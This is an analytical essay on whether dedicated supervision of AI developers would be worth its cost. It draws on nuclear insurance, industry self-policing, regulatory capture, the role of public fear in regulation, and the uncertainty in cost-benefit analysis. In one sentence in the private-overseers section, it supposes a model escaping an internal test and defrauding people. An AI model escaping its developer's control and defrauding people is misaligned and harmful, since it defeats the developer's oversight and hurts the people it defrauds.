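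The blogger aashishreddy argues that this arrangement improved safety, because insurers send engineers to inspect the plants and each owner has a stake in how the others run theirs. But the owners' financial incentive seems small. After a $100 billion accident at a plant with one reactor, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owner would owe another $158 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the damage and the same as the owner of any other reactor would owe. The owner would also lose the plant, which is probably a stronger incentive.

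Owners have even less incentive to watch each other. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a very large accident somewhere else in the country, the shared layer would cost an owner an average of $158,000 per reactor a year, about the pay of one engineer. The Act is therefore better at providing some money for victims than at preventing accidents, and prevention falls mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

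AI developers would be harder to insure than reactors. aashishreddy points out that nuclear insurers could study stable designs and past incidents, while AI systems change quickly and have no record of catastrophes for estimating premiums. It would also be harder to prove that a model caused a particular disaster, especially if several people's actions came between the two. Governments would probably have to cover the largest losses, as aashishreddy proposes. Doing so would give them more reason to watch the developers, just as insuring bank deposits gives them a reason to watch banks.

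### Industry self-policing

American nuclear plant owners inspect one another's plants through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). aashishreddy attributes its creation partly to the shared layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a more likely reason, because it threatened the future of the whole industry and the owners founded INPO months later, in 1979.

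INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to evaluate each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and gives the results to the owner in confidence. A bad grade embarrasses the chief executive in front of his peers and can raise the cost of insuring the plant itself. The evaluators from other plants know what to look for because they run similar plants, and the evaluations cost the public nothing directly.

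Yet INPO has always worked beside a government regulator that has its own inspectors, so we can't conclude from its record that self-policing would be enough. Joseph Rees recounts in his history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. The plant's owner replaced its leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut down the reactors in 1987. The example also counts against dedicated supervision, because the commission had resident inspectors at Peach Bottom but learned about the sleeping from a tip.

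### Private overseers for AI developers

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, proposes combining private oversight with a change in liability. He is concerned about lawsuits over harm that customers do with an AI model. He compares AI to electricity or telephone service, where victims generally cannot sue the provider when a customer uses the service to commit a crime. If victims could sue AI developers for such misuse, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first safety standards. Lawyers would also tend to sue the company with the most money, not the one most at fault.

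Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a public commission to license several private overseers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer over customers' misuse of its models unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own conduct, for example if a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

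Ball expects competition between overseers to keep costs down and encourage new methods. He also thinks private bodies would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and depend less on Congress for money. But a developer could leave a strict overseer, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for a favourable credit rating. To deter this, the commission could cancel a lax overseer's licence, and every developer the overseer had certified would then lose its protection. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, since it would punish careful developers along with careless ones. The commission might therefore hesitate to use it, and a developer could count on that hesitation.

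Ball suggests that legislators could limit full protection from liability to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Large developers would then be protected from claims they could afford to pay, but still liable for harms that might exceed everything they own. Preventing the worst accidents would depend mostly on the overseers' standards. A yearly audit would suit problems that develop slowly better than those that develop quickly, although Ball would let overseers monitor developers more often.

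California considered a similar exchange in its bill SB 813, which at first offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But in the text enacted in September 2026, an audit is only a factor for a court to consider (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

Bennett argues that evasion is a greater problem for every other kind of regulation. That holds for yearly audits and insurers' visits, but it is less convincing for strict liability. Victims can tell that a reactor has melted down without knowing how the firm trained its staff, and they don't have to prove that the firm was careless. Evasion matters there mainly when the firm can hide that it caused the harm.

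### Capture

Bennett accepts that regulatory capture is different, because supervision tends to make it worse. Supervisors have wide discretion, so a firm gains a great deal by winning them over.

Capture can work through jobs, since an official who hopes for a well-paid position at a bank has a reason not to annoy it. It can also work through a shared outlook, when an official who spends years among a bank's staff comes to see its problems as they do. Dedicated supervision especially encourages a shared outlook because it relies on long relationships to get information. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to review its supervision before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Leniency doesn't prove capture, though, since officials may be slow or unsure, as they were before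 Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

A captured team prevents less harm, so capture lowers r. The imaginary firm's team cost $3 million a year and prevented $3.3 million of harm. If capture made the team 10 per cent less effective, it would have no net benefit.

Capture can also raise B (the forgone benefit plus the harm from supervisors' errors) if officials protect a firm from competitors whose products would have been useful. Ball worries more about pressure from outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. Any central regulator with enough power would attract this pressure, with or without a standing team.

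Wills recommends several remedies for capture, and most of them sacrifice some of the benefits of a dedicated team:

- Agencies could move supervisors to a different firm at least every five years. If an official needs a year to understand a firm, this would use up at least a fifth of her time there.
- A cooling-off period of several years would stop supervisors from going straight to work for a firm they had overseen. US law already imposes one year on senior bank examiners. A longer ban would make it harder to recruit people with AI expertise, who might not want to give up their best-paid alternative.
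- Officials could examine the same issue at several firms at once, which would make unusually gentle treatment of one firm easier to see. The Federal Reserve already does this at the largest banks.
- Several agencies could supervise the same firm, so that it would have to win over all of them. This raises C, the cost of staff and compliance, and each agency may assume that another is dealing with a problem.

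He also suggests doing less of the work at the firm's premises, having outsiders review supervisors' decisions, hiring people with different views, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. The last of these seems a sensible place to start, because it costs little and the team loses no knowledge.

*Large Bank Supervision* (GAO-19-69), a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how one bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, applies such safeguards. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the regulator had policies that reduced the risk of capture but could do more, including by documenting its decisions better. An examiner may drop a criticism because the bank has fixed the problem or because its managers have worn her down, and a reviewer can't tell which unless she writes down her reasons.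 The GAO audited safeguards and did not measure capture, so its study gives little idea of how much capture lowers r.

### Arbitrary decisions, secrecy and growing scope

Discretion can also make supervisors too strict. One official may object to a practice that a colleague assigned to a rival firm allows. A firm that can't predict her reaction may abandon a useful product instead of asking about it. These losses raise B, and the time the firm spends guessing what she wants raises C. Appeals are a limited remedy, because a firm that will meet the same official next month has a reason not to challenge her.

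Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see whether supervisors are too lenient, which lowers r, or too strict, which raises B. Supervisors promise confidentiality so that firms will share commercially sensitive information, and American banks generally aren't allowed to publish their supervisory ratings. If officials published everything, firms would tell them less, which would also lower r. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent reviewer see the records in confidence, or to publish them after a delay.

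A team's scope can also grow. Wills fears that an agency created to prevent AI catastrophes would gradually take on privacy, discrimination and other problems that don't need intensive supervision. The extra work would raise C and B, and it would lower r if it distracted the team from catastrophic risks. Something like this has happened in banking, where examiners used to assess a bank's "reputational risk". Critics complained that this let examiners press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. The Federal Reserve removed the category from its examinations in 2025. Bennett would give the other problems to other regulators, though he admits that this would be difficult.

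### Holding a firm's secrets

When supervisors hold a firm's secrets, thieves can steal them from the supervisors as well as from the firm. If this added a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a theft that did $10 billion of harm, it would raise B by $1 million a year, a third of what the imaginary firm's team costs.

In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that hackers had accessed its officials' emails, which contained sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back what they sent the agency electronically, according to Bloomberg. A theft can therefore also lower r by making firms less willing to share information with their supervisors.

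An AI developer's most valuable secret is often a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bennett recommends that supervisors examine the weights at the company's offices and never take a copy. This would avoid creating the most dangerous copy, but officials would still write notes and emails about what they had seen, including any weaknesses in the company's security.

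## The case that public fear explains nuclear supervision better than expected cost

Nuclear power is a standard example of an industry where the cost of accidents justifies dedicated continuous supervision. But some writers think public fear explains this supervision better. They argue that governments regulate nuclear power more strictly than its expected harm warrants because its accidents are dramatic and frightening.

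The claim is that supervision costs more than the harm it prevents (r × H < C + B), and that governments overspent because of salience, meaning how vivid a risk is in public and political attention. Overspending and salience can each occur without the other. An agency might overspend because it wants to grow, and a frightened public might demand supervision that happens to be worth its cost.

Two industries could each cause $12 million of expected harm a year, one through small accidents every month and the other through a slight chance of an accident that would empty a city. If prevention worked equally well in both, a regulator who cared only about expected harm would spend the same on each, while one who followed public attention would spend more on the second.

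### How fear becomes regulation

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised research on public attitudes to such risks in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Researchers had asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first. Risk experts put it twentieth, behind swimming and bicycles, and their rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths.

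Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of how people saw a hazard. People dread a risk when they feel they can't control it and when it could kill many people at once. They also worry more about risks that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both groups. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

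The public may have feared reactors without thinking that they were killing many people. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. But many of the respondents expected tens of thousands of deaths in a disastrous year. They didn't say how probable such a year was, so their answers can't show whether they overestimated expected harm.

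*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm can also grow without new evidence. People judge a danger to be more probable when they can easily recall an example of it. If some people express alarm, others treat that as evidence and repeat it, which gives everyone more examples to recall. Those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Activists, or companies that stand to gain, can speed this up by publicising striking incidents.

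Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how such alarm changes policy after "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. These events give groups that already wanted a change a chance to press for it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put less weight on single disasters. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argue that policy can stay stable for decades while a small group of specialists controls an issue, then change quickly when outsiders get involved. Nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Critics took their case to courts, state governments and other committees. Before any famous accident at an American nuclear plant, Congress had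 split the agency in 1974, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor held, so very little radiation escaped. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the main effect on public health was mental stress, and called for fundamental changes at the NRC.

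The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. It required better training for operators, new instruments in control rooms, and stronger emergency plans. It also made plants check whether workers could safely reach vital equipment after an accident.

The NRC authorised its resident inspector programme in 1977 and posted the first inspectors in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Inspectors had previously travelled to plants from regional offices. After the accident, the NRC expanded the programme until every site had at least two residents. The accident therefore helps to explain the number of resident inspectors, but not the original decision to have them. Public controversy over nuclear safety was already intense by 1977, so earlier fears may have contributed to that decision.

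The expansion is also hard to classify as an overreaction, because an accident provides information as well as alarm. Three Mile Island showed that trained operators could turn a stuck valve into a meltdown. A regulator that cared only about expected harm would also have raised its estimate of H, and might have sent more inspectors. Stricter regulation after a disaster is better evidence of fear when it goes well beyond what the new information justifies, or when officials adopt it despite knowing it costs more than it is worth.

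### Chernobyl and the reactors nobody built

The largest estimate of the harm done by nuclear fear concerns reactor construction. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material across Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), compares the growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries. The average country added about 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterwards. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the fall was about 0.7 a year. In the others, the fall appeared only after the researchers adjusted for national income or each country's existing trend.

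Producers of coal, oil and gas may have exploited the public's fear. In the US Congress, donations from fossil-fuel companies were correlated with votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl. These donations also rose by about 40 per cent relative to those from other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate is imprecise. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against nuclear power but did not talk more about health in general. These findings fit Kuran and Sunstein's account, in which people who stand to gain from public alarm help to spread it.

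The paper then estimates how many years of life were lost to air pollution because of the missing reactors. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 suggest that when a nuclear plant opened, particle pollution over the nearest city fell by about a fifth. From this the researchers calculate that an additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They multiply the 0.3 missing reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 reactors, and so a loss of about 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

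Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally, partly because they have no pollution data from before 2001. They also seem to have counted each reactor as a plant. The saving of 816,000 years is per plant, but the 389 are reactors, and many plants have more than one. If the average plant had two, the total would fall by half.

The timing is a more serious problem, at least for the United States. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978 and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The number of reactors in operation kept rising after Chernobyl, to a peak of 112 in 1990, because reactors take many years to build and some ordered long before were still opening. The paper's American figure is based on the assumption that Chernobyl prevented 173 reactors, but utilities had stopped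 ordering them eight years before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as one factor among several.

Fear could still have delayed or stopped reactors that were already under construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme case. Its owner spent about $6 billion to finish it, but the county and the state refused to take part in the evacuation planning that the NRC had required since Three Mile Island. In 1989, the owner agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially.

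Little other statistical work exists to check these results against. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies of how accidents affect nuclear policy. Chernobyl probably slowed construction in some countries, and even 1 per cent of the estimated loss would be 3 million years of life. But Makarin and colleagues could not estimate the harm from accidents that the unbuilt reactors might have had, so even an accurate figure for pollution would not show the net effect of building fewer reactors.

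### Tables of cost per year of life

Another way to look for excessive regulation is to compare what rules cost for each year of life they save. Tammy Tengs and colleagues did this for 587 measures in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995). The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical treatments, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Limits on radiation emissions from nuclear plants were among the most expensive measures, at about $100 million or more.

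If these figures are right, governments could save more lives with the same money by moving it from the most expensive measures to the cheapest. The pattern also roughly matches Slovic's finding that invisible poisons and radiation frighten people more than familiar diseases do.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that such tables make regulation look more wasteful than it is. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), she examined an earlier table by the economist John Morrall, which included rules that agencies had proposed but never adopted. Some of the highest costs also came from Morrall's choice to discount future deaths at 10 per cent a year. At that rate, 100 deaths thirty years from now count as fewer than six today. Discounting has a large effect on radiation rules because the cancers they prevent would take years to appear.

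Heinzerling later made a similar objection to the use of Tengs's data. Tengs and John Graham had argued from part of the data that better priorities could save 60,000 more lives a year. Heinzerling found that of the 90 environmental measures they used, the government had put only 11 into effect. Rejecting a proposal because it costs too much is evidence that an agency considers costs. Her criticism makes the tables poor evidence of how much fear has distorted regulation, though it doesn't show that the rules governments did adopt were cheap.

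### The filters that the NRC did not require

An NRC decision after the Fukushima disaster allows a closer test, because the agency's staff published their figures before the commissioners voted. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Operators struggled to vent the steam and gas building up inside the containment, the sealed structure around each reactor. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments.

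In 2012 the NRC ordered reliable vents at all 31 reactors. It found them necessary for adequate protection of the public, and when it makes that finding it may not consider costs. Its staff then studied two further improvements, which they treated as optional and so subject to a cost-benefit test: a stronger vent that would still work after the core had melted, and a filter to catch radioactive particles on their way out.

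In the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* (2012), staff assumed a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident in which the equipment would help. They estimated that a filter would reduce the public's radiation dose, added up over everyone exposed, by an average of 8.2 person-rem a year. At the NRC's value of $2,000 per person-rem, this was worth $16,400 a year, or about $290,000 over the 25 years left on an average reactor's licence, with future benefits discounted at 3 per cent a year. Staff valued the other benefits similarly.

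| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the public and workers | $0.16 million | $0.31 million |
| Property outside the plant | $0.35 million | $0.60 million |
| Property at the plant | $0.27 million | $0.43 million |
| Total benefit | $0.78 million | $1.34 million |
| Total cost | $2.03 million | $16.13 million |

The filter's cost was about twelve times its benefit, so the accident would have to be twelve times as probable for the filter to break even. When staff assumed the accident was ten times as probable, the filter's benefit was still $2.7 million less than its cost. The benefit exceeded the cost, by about $350,000, only when they also doubled the value of avoiding a dose of radiation. Some outsiders thought a filter would cost $30 million to $45 million, which would have made the result much worse.

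The staff recommended filters anyway, arguing that the calculation was very uncertain and left out important considerations. In a study of one plant, this kind of containment had about a 75 per cent chance of failing if the core melted. Fukushima had also shown that one event could damage several reactors, and most other countries with such reactors had installed filters or planned to.

The estimates already allowed for containment failure, so using it as a separate reason risks counting it twice. Other countries' filters are also weak evidence, since some of those countries installed them after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, perhaps out of the same fear. Uncertainty about the accident's probability is a better argument, but that uncertainty would have to be large to justify a twelvefold increase.

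The nuclear industry and the NRC's own advisory committee preferred a more flexible option, which was to set a standard for how well each plant should contain radioactive material and let the plant decide how to meet it. *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2012) reports that the staff thought this would work but take too long.

In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents but not filters. They gave the staff a year to prepare the technical basis for a possible filtering rule, the NRC (2013) told Edward Markey, a member of Congress who had pressed for action. The vote was 3 to 2, according to SEJ's *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported ordering filters immediately, according to an advocacy group's statement in Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff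 Safety Recommendation* (2013).

The staff submitted a draft basis for the rule in June 2015. That August the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against asking for public comment on it, according to Markey's office (2015), and the proposal ended.

The commissioners rejected the filters, which had by far the worst ratio of cost to benefit of the options. If fear determined nuclear regulation, the filters should have been easy to approve, because the accident was recent, members of Congress were demanding filters and the agency's own experts supported them. The stronger vents that the commissioners did order also failed the staff's test, with costs about 2.6 times the benefits. Across 31 reactors, the vents' costs exceeded their benefits by about $39 million, compared with $458 million for the filters. After Fukushima, the NRC seems to have been willing to order changes whose costs exceeded their benefits,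 but not by very much.

The episode also illustrates Heinzerling's criticism. A table of nuclear regulations that listed filters would include a rule the NRC never adopted. Dividing a filter's cost by the years of life saved would also be misleading, because more than three-quarters of the estimated benefit came from protecting property.

### Whether to count fear as harm

Defenders of strict regulation can reply that fear and its consequences are part of the cost of an accident. About 140,000 people left their homes after Three Mile Island. Japanese officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, many among elderly people, to the evacuation and its aftermath. On this view, those deaths count toward the cost of the accident even though some of the evacuations may have been unnecessary.

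Public fear after an accident may also lead a government to close reactors that were never in danger. The NRC's staff noted that this happened after Fukushima but left such closures out of their main estimate. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of direct damage and lead the government to close other reactors at a cost of $40 billion. Preventing the accident would then be worth $50 billion, even if the closures would be a mistake. An analyst who expects the closures should include their cost in H.

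But if fear counts as harm, anyone who spreads alarm, including the competitors that Makarin and colleagues describe, makes more supervision look worthwhile. There may also be cheaper ways to reduce the harm that fear does. A government might save more lives by planning better evacuations, or by moving fewer people, than by assigning more inspectors. Any calculation of what a team would add should include those measures in the next-best regime.

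When the owner of Three Mile Island wanted to restart the plant's undamaged reactor, local residents argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm of living with the risk. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that federal environmental law did not require the agency to do so.

Supervision might reduce fear if people trusted the supervisors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with corruption, secrecy and concentrated power, and that building nuclear plants depends on public confidence. If inspectors made people willing to accept a useful plant, B would fall and might become negative. This is at least possible in nuclear power, where the NRC publishes most of its inspectors' findings, but much less plausible in banking, where supervisors keep their ratings secret.

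### When few accidents happen

Another reply is that nuclear accidents may be rare because regulation is strict. Nobody can observe H while a supervisory team is at work, only the harm that remains. If this is h, then

h = (1 − r)H

and the harm that supervision prevents is

rH = rh / (1 − r)

Suppose a supervision team costs $3 million a year and removes 80 per cent of a plant's expected harm, leaving $2 million a year. H, the expected harm without supervision, is then $10 million a year, and the team prevents $8 million of it. A critic might object that the team costs more than the harm it could prevent, but this counts only the $2 million that remains under supervision.

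| Share of harm the team removes | Harm without the team | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 million | $0 |
| 20% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 60% | $5 million | $3 million |
| 80% | $10 million | $8 million |

In this example, the team is worth its cost if it removes more than 60 per cent of the harm. The observed $2 million of harm is consistent with every row, so we can't tell from a low accident rate whether the team is nearly useless or very effective. Good reactor design, careful owners and the industry's own inspections could also explain the low rate.

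### Supervision and the other rules

Most evidence of excessive nuclear regulation concerns things other than inspectors. The Chernobyl study is about reactors that were never built, the most expensive nuclear measures in Tengs's table are limits on emissions, and the filters were equipment. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This suggests that local opposition raises costs, but only during construction.

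Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that regulation costs the average American nuclear plant about $60 million a year, but that figure combines fees, other regulatory costs and liabilities. An inspector's visit, a redesigned cooling system and a two-year delay in opening a plant are different expenses, and cutting one needn't affect the others. Of the evidence above, only the expansion of resident inspection after Three Mile Island is directly about supervision. It suggests that a dramatic accident can increase supervision, but doesn't show that the additional inspectors cost more than they were worth.

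Still, excessive rules can change the value of supervision. If a plant follows a useless rule only because an inspector is there, the money it wastes on complying belongs in C. Strict design rules can also leave less harm for inspectors to prevent, just as effective insurance would.

Slower construction has the opposite effect, because it keeps old reactors running. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere. They used records of past incidents to estimate how risk increases with age, and found that democracies' reactors had become riskier. Non-democracies may report fewer of their incidents, which makes the estimate less certain. But if the estimate is right, fear of new reactors has increased the expected harm from existing ones and so strengthened the case for watching them closely.

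### Dangers that attract too little attention

Focusing on salient dangers can also leave others with too little supervision. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC and reactor designers concentrated on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipes, about the most dramatic failure they could imagine. They paid less attention to small leaks and operator confusion. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers recognised the danger and wrote warnings, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

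Offshore oil drilling received little supervision before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in April 2010. Early that year the US Minerals Management Service had about 60 inspectors for several thousand oil and gas facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The government soon broke up the agency and began hiring many more inspectors. Much of the danger had existed before the disaster, although the disaster did teach officials something about the risk.

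Air pollution from burning coal may never produce such a moment. It kills people continuously, mostly through ordinary illnesses, and nobody can identify which deaths it caused. Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism can work in reverse here, because people who hear no alarm may assume there is nothing to worry about.

An unprecedented danger has no past disaster to draw attention to it. Suppose a new industry has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion, so expected harm is $1 billion a year. A dedicated team of regulators that cut this by a tenth for $30 million a year would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, more than three times its cost. But a government that waited for a disaster before acting would probably not assign the team until the accident had happened. The lack of a dedicated team in an industry is therefore weak evidence that the industry doesn't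 need one.

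## The case that cost-benefit figures cannot settle the question

Some lawyers and economists doubt that the test r × H > C + B can decide anything about rare disasters, because its inputs are so uncertain. It requires figures for the share of harm that supervision removes, the expected harm, the cost of staff and compliance, and the losses from delay and error. An agency can read its staff costs from a budget, but somebody has to estimate nearly everything else. If reasonable people can put H at either $5 million or $500 million a year, they can use the test to reach whichever answer they wanted.

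### The price of a financial crisis

Coates (2015), a Harvard law professor, makes this argument about finance in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*. He examined what a full calculation would require for six financial rules, including Basel III, the international agreement that raised capital requirements for banks after the 2008 crisis. He concluded that the results could only be "guesstimated".

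The benefit of Basel III is fewer or milder crises, so an analyst has to know what a crisis costs. The committee that wrote the agreement reviewed the research, including 13 studies that added up the losses over time. The average loss in those studies ranged from 16 to 302 per cent of a year's output.

The studies disagree partly about whether an economy ever recovers. If a crisis keeps output 5 per cent below its old path for four years and then ends, the loss is about 20 per cent of a year's output. If output stays 5 per cent lower forever, the loss is 100 per cent of a year's output at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, and 200 per cent at a rate of 2.5 per cent. The damage also depends on how governments respond, which an analyst of the next crisis has to predict. After 2008 the United States borrowed heavily to support its economy, while Britain cut back early.

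Estimates of the probability of a crisis also vary. The Basel committee averaged past crises and got 4.5 per cent a year, or about one every 22 years. Britain's financial regulator used a statistical model and got figures from 0.7 per cent for Germany to 21.7 per cent for Britain. Coates takes this range as a sign that the estimates are fragile, though some of the gap may be a real difference between the two countries. Even if everyone accepted 4.5 per cent, expected harm would range from 0.7 to 13.6 per cent of output a year, depending on the study.

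The last step is to estimate how much a rule reduces the danger. Coates thinks this is slightly easier for capital requirements than for the other rules, because a bank that runs out of capital is by definition insolvent. Supervision has no such link to failure, and nobody can predict how many failures an examiner's questions will prevent. His argument therefore applies even more strongly to r than to the effect of a capital rule.

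He also warns that an agency free to pick any figure between 16 and 302 per cent can justify almost any rule, and that the calculation makes its judgement look like a measurement. He still wants regulators to think through costs and benefits and to keep researching them, but he objects to laws that make them produce figures for a court to review.

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations*, reply that regulators make these estimates anyway. A 5 per cent capital requirement imposes a cost on banks and makes sense only if the benefit from avoided crises is at least as large. If the regulator publishes its figures, economists can attack the weak ones and do research to improve them. Otherwise they have to guess what the regulator was thinking. Posner and Weyl add that finance is an easier subject than the environment, because most of its costs and benefits are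 already measured in money and its markets produce huge amounts of data.

They also doubt expert judgement as an alternative, because it didn't prevent the 2008 crisis and because experts, like other people, overreact to vivid events. The nuclear filters support their case, since the NRC staff's published calculation let outsiders see that the staff were recommending equipment whose cost far exceeded its estimated benefit.

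But working backwards from a decision shows only what a regulator would have to believe for the decision to make sense. The regulator may have acted for some other reason, such as pressure from Congress. The estimate is also about crises, while most market data come from ordinary years.

Doubts about measurement come from more than one political side. John Cochrane, an economist who considers most financial regulation wasteful, shares them. In *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, Cochrane (2014) points out that an environmental rule usually concerns a simple act such as releasing a pollutant, while the effects of a financial rule depend on how people, markets and politicians react to it. In a blog post, Cochrane (2014) predicted that interest groups would capture a formal cost-benefit process just as they capture ordinary regulation.

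Posner and Weyl make the stronger case on whether to write the numbers down, and Coates on how far to trust them. For supervision, the uncertainty matters only if the decision changes within the range of believable estimates. If a supervisory team is worth its cost even at the lowest estimate, a nineteenfold range does not affect the decision.

### Judging supervisors by results

It is difficult to avoid forecasts by looking at how supervised firms turned out. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016) explain why in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*. In their model, a bank chooses to be careful or risky. Supervisors then receive an imperfect signal of its choice and intervene more strongly if the bank looks risky. A careful bank can still fail through bad luck.

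A bank is most likely to fail if it takes risks and its supervisors miss them. But that combination may be rare, so a bank's failure alone does not show that it occurred. The figures in the table are invented and cover 10,000 bank-years, where a bank-year is one bank observed for one year. In this example, nine in ten banks are careful, and supervisors judge nine in ten banks correctly.

| What the bank did | What supervisors thought | Bank-years | Chance of failure | Failures |
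|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 8,100 | 0.5% | about 40 |
| Careful | Risky | 900 | 0.2% | about 2 |
| Risky | Risky | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Risky | Careful | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Half of the failures happen at careful banks whose supervisors made no mistake. If the chance of failure in the last row were 50 per cent instead of 20, missed risks would become the most common cause. The ranking of causes depends on numbers that nobody can observe from a failure.

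Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a summary by the same economists, concludes that it is "nearly impossible to draw inference" from a single bad outcome. That is a little too strong. In the table, supervisors miss a risky bank in 1 per cent of bank-years but in about 25 per cent of failures, so a failure should make us much more suspicious of them. Investigators can also read the examiners' files, which may show whether anyone noticed the problem. Two of the three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks and so has an interest in not being blamed for every failure, but their point about inference is still sound.

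A clean record is even less informative. If eight firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, the chance of no disaster in 50 years is 67 per cent. If a supervisory team at each firm halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to 82 per cent. Fifty years without a disaster would therefore hardly help us tell whether the teams work.

### When the worst cases dominate

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected harm from some disasters may have no finite value.

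His argument starts from how little we can learn from experience about extreme events. Suppose we think the yearly chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. We should use the average, about 1 in 2,000, which is close to the worse figure. Uncertainty about the odds therefore makes extreme losses more probable in the calculation than a confident, optimistic estimate would.

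In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of a loss falls at least exponentially as the loss grows. It might halve with every extra billion dollars of damage, for example. In a fat-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about the odds tends to produce fat tails, even after people have learned what they can from the evidence.

The table compares a thin-tailed case, in which the probability halves with each extra $1 billion of loss, with a fat-tailed case, in which it falls to a fifth each time the loss grows tenfold.

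| Loss | Thin-tailed probability | Adds to expected harm | Fat-tailed probability | Adds to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 51,200 | $0.2 million | 1 in 500 | $20 million |
| $100 billion | practically zero | practically zero | 1 in 2,500 | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | practically zero | practically zero | 1 in 12,500 | $80 million |
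| $10 trillion | practically zero | practically zero | 1 in 62,500 | $160 million |

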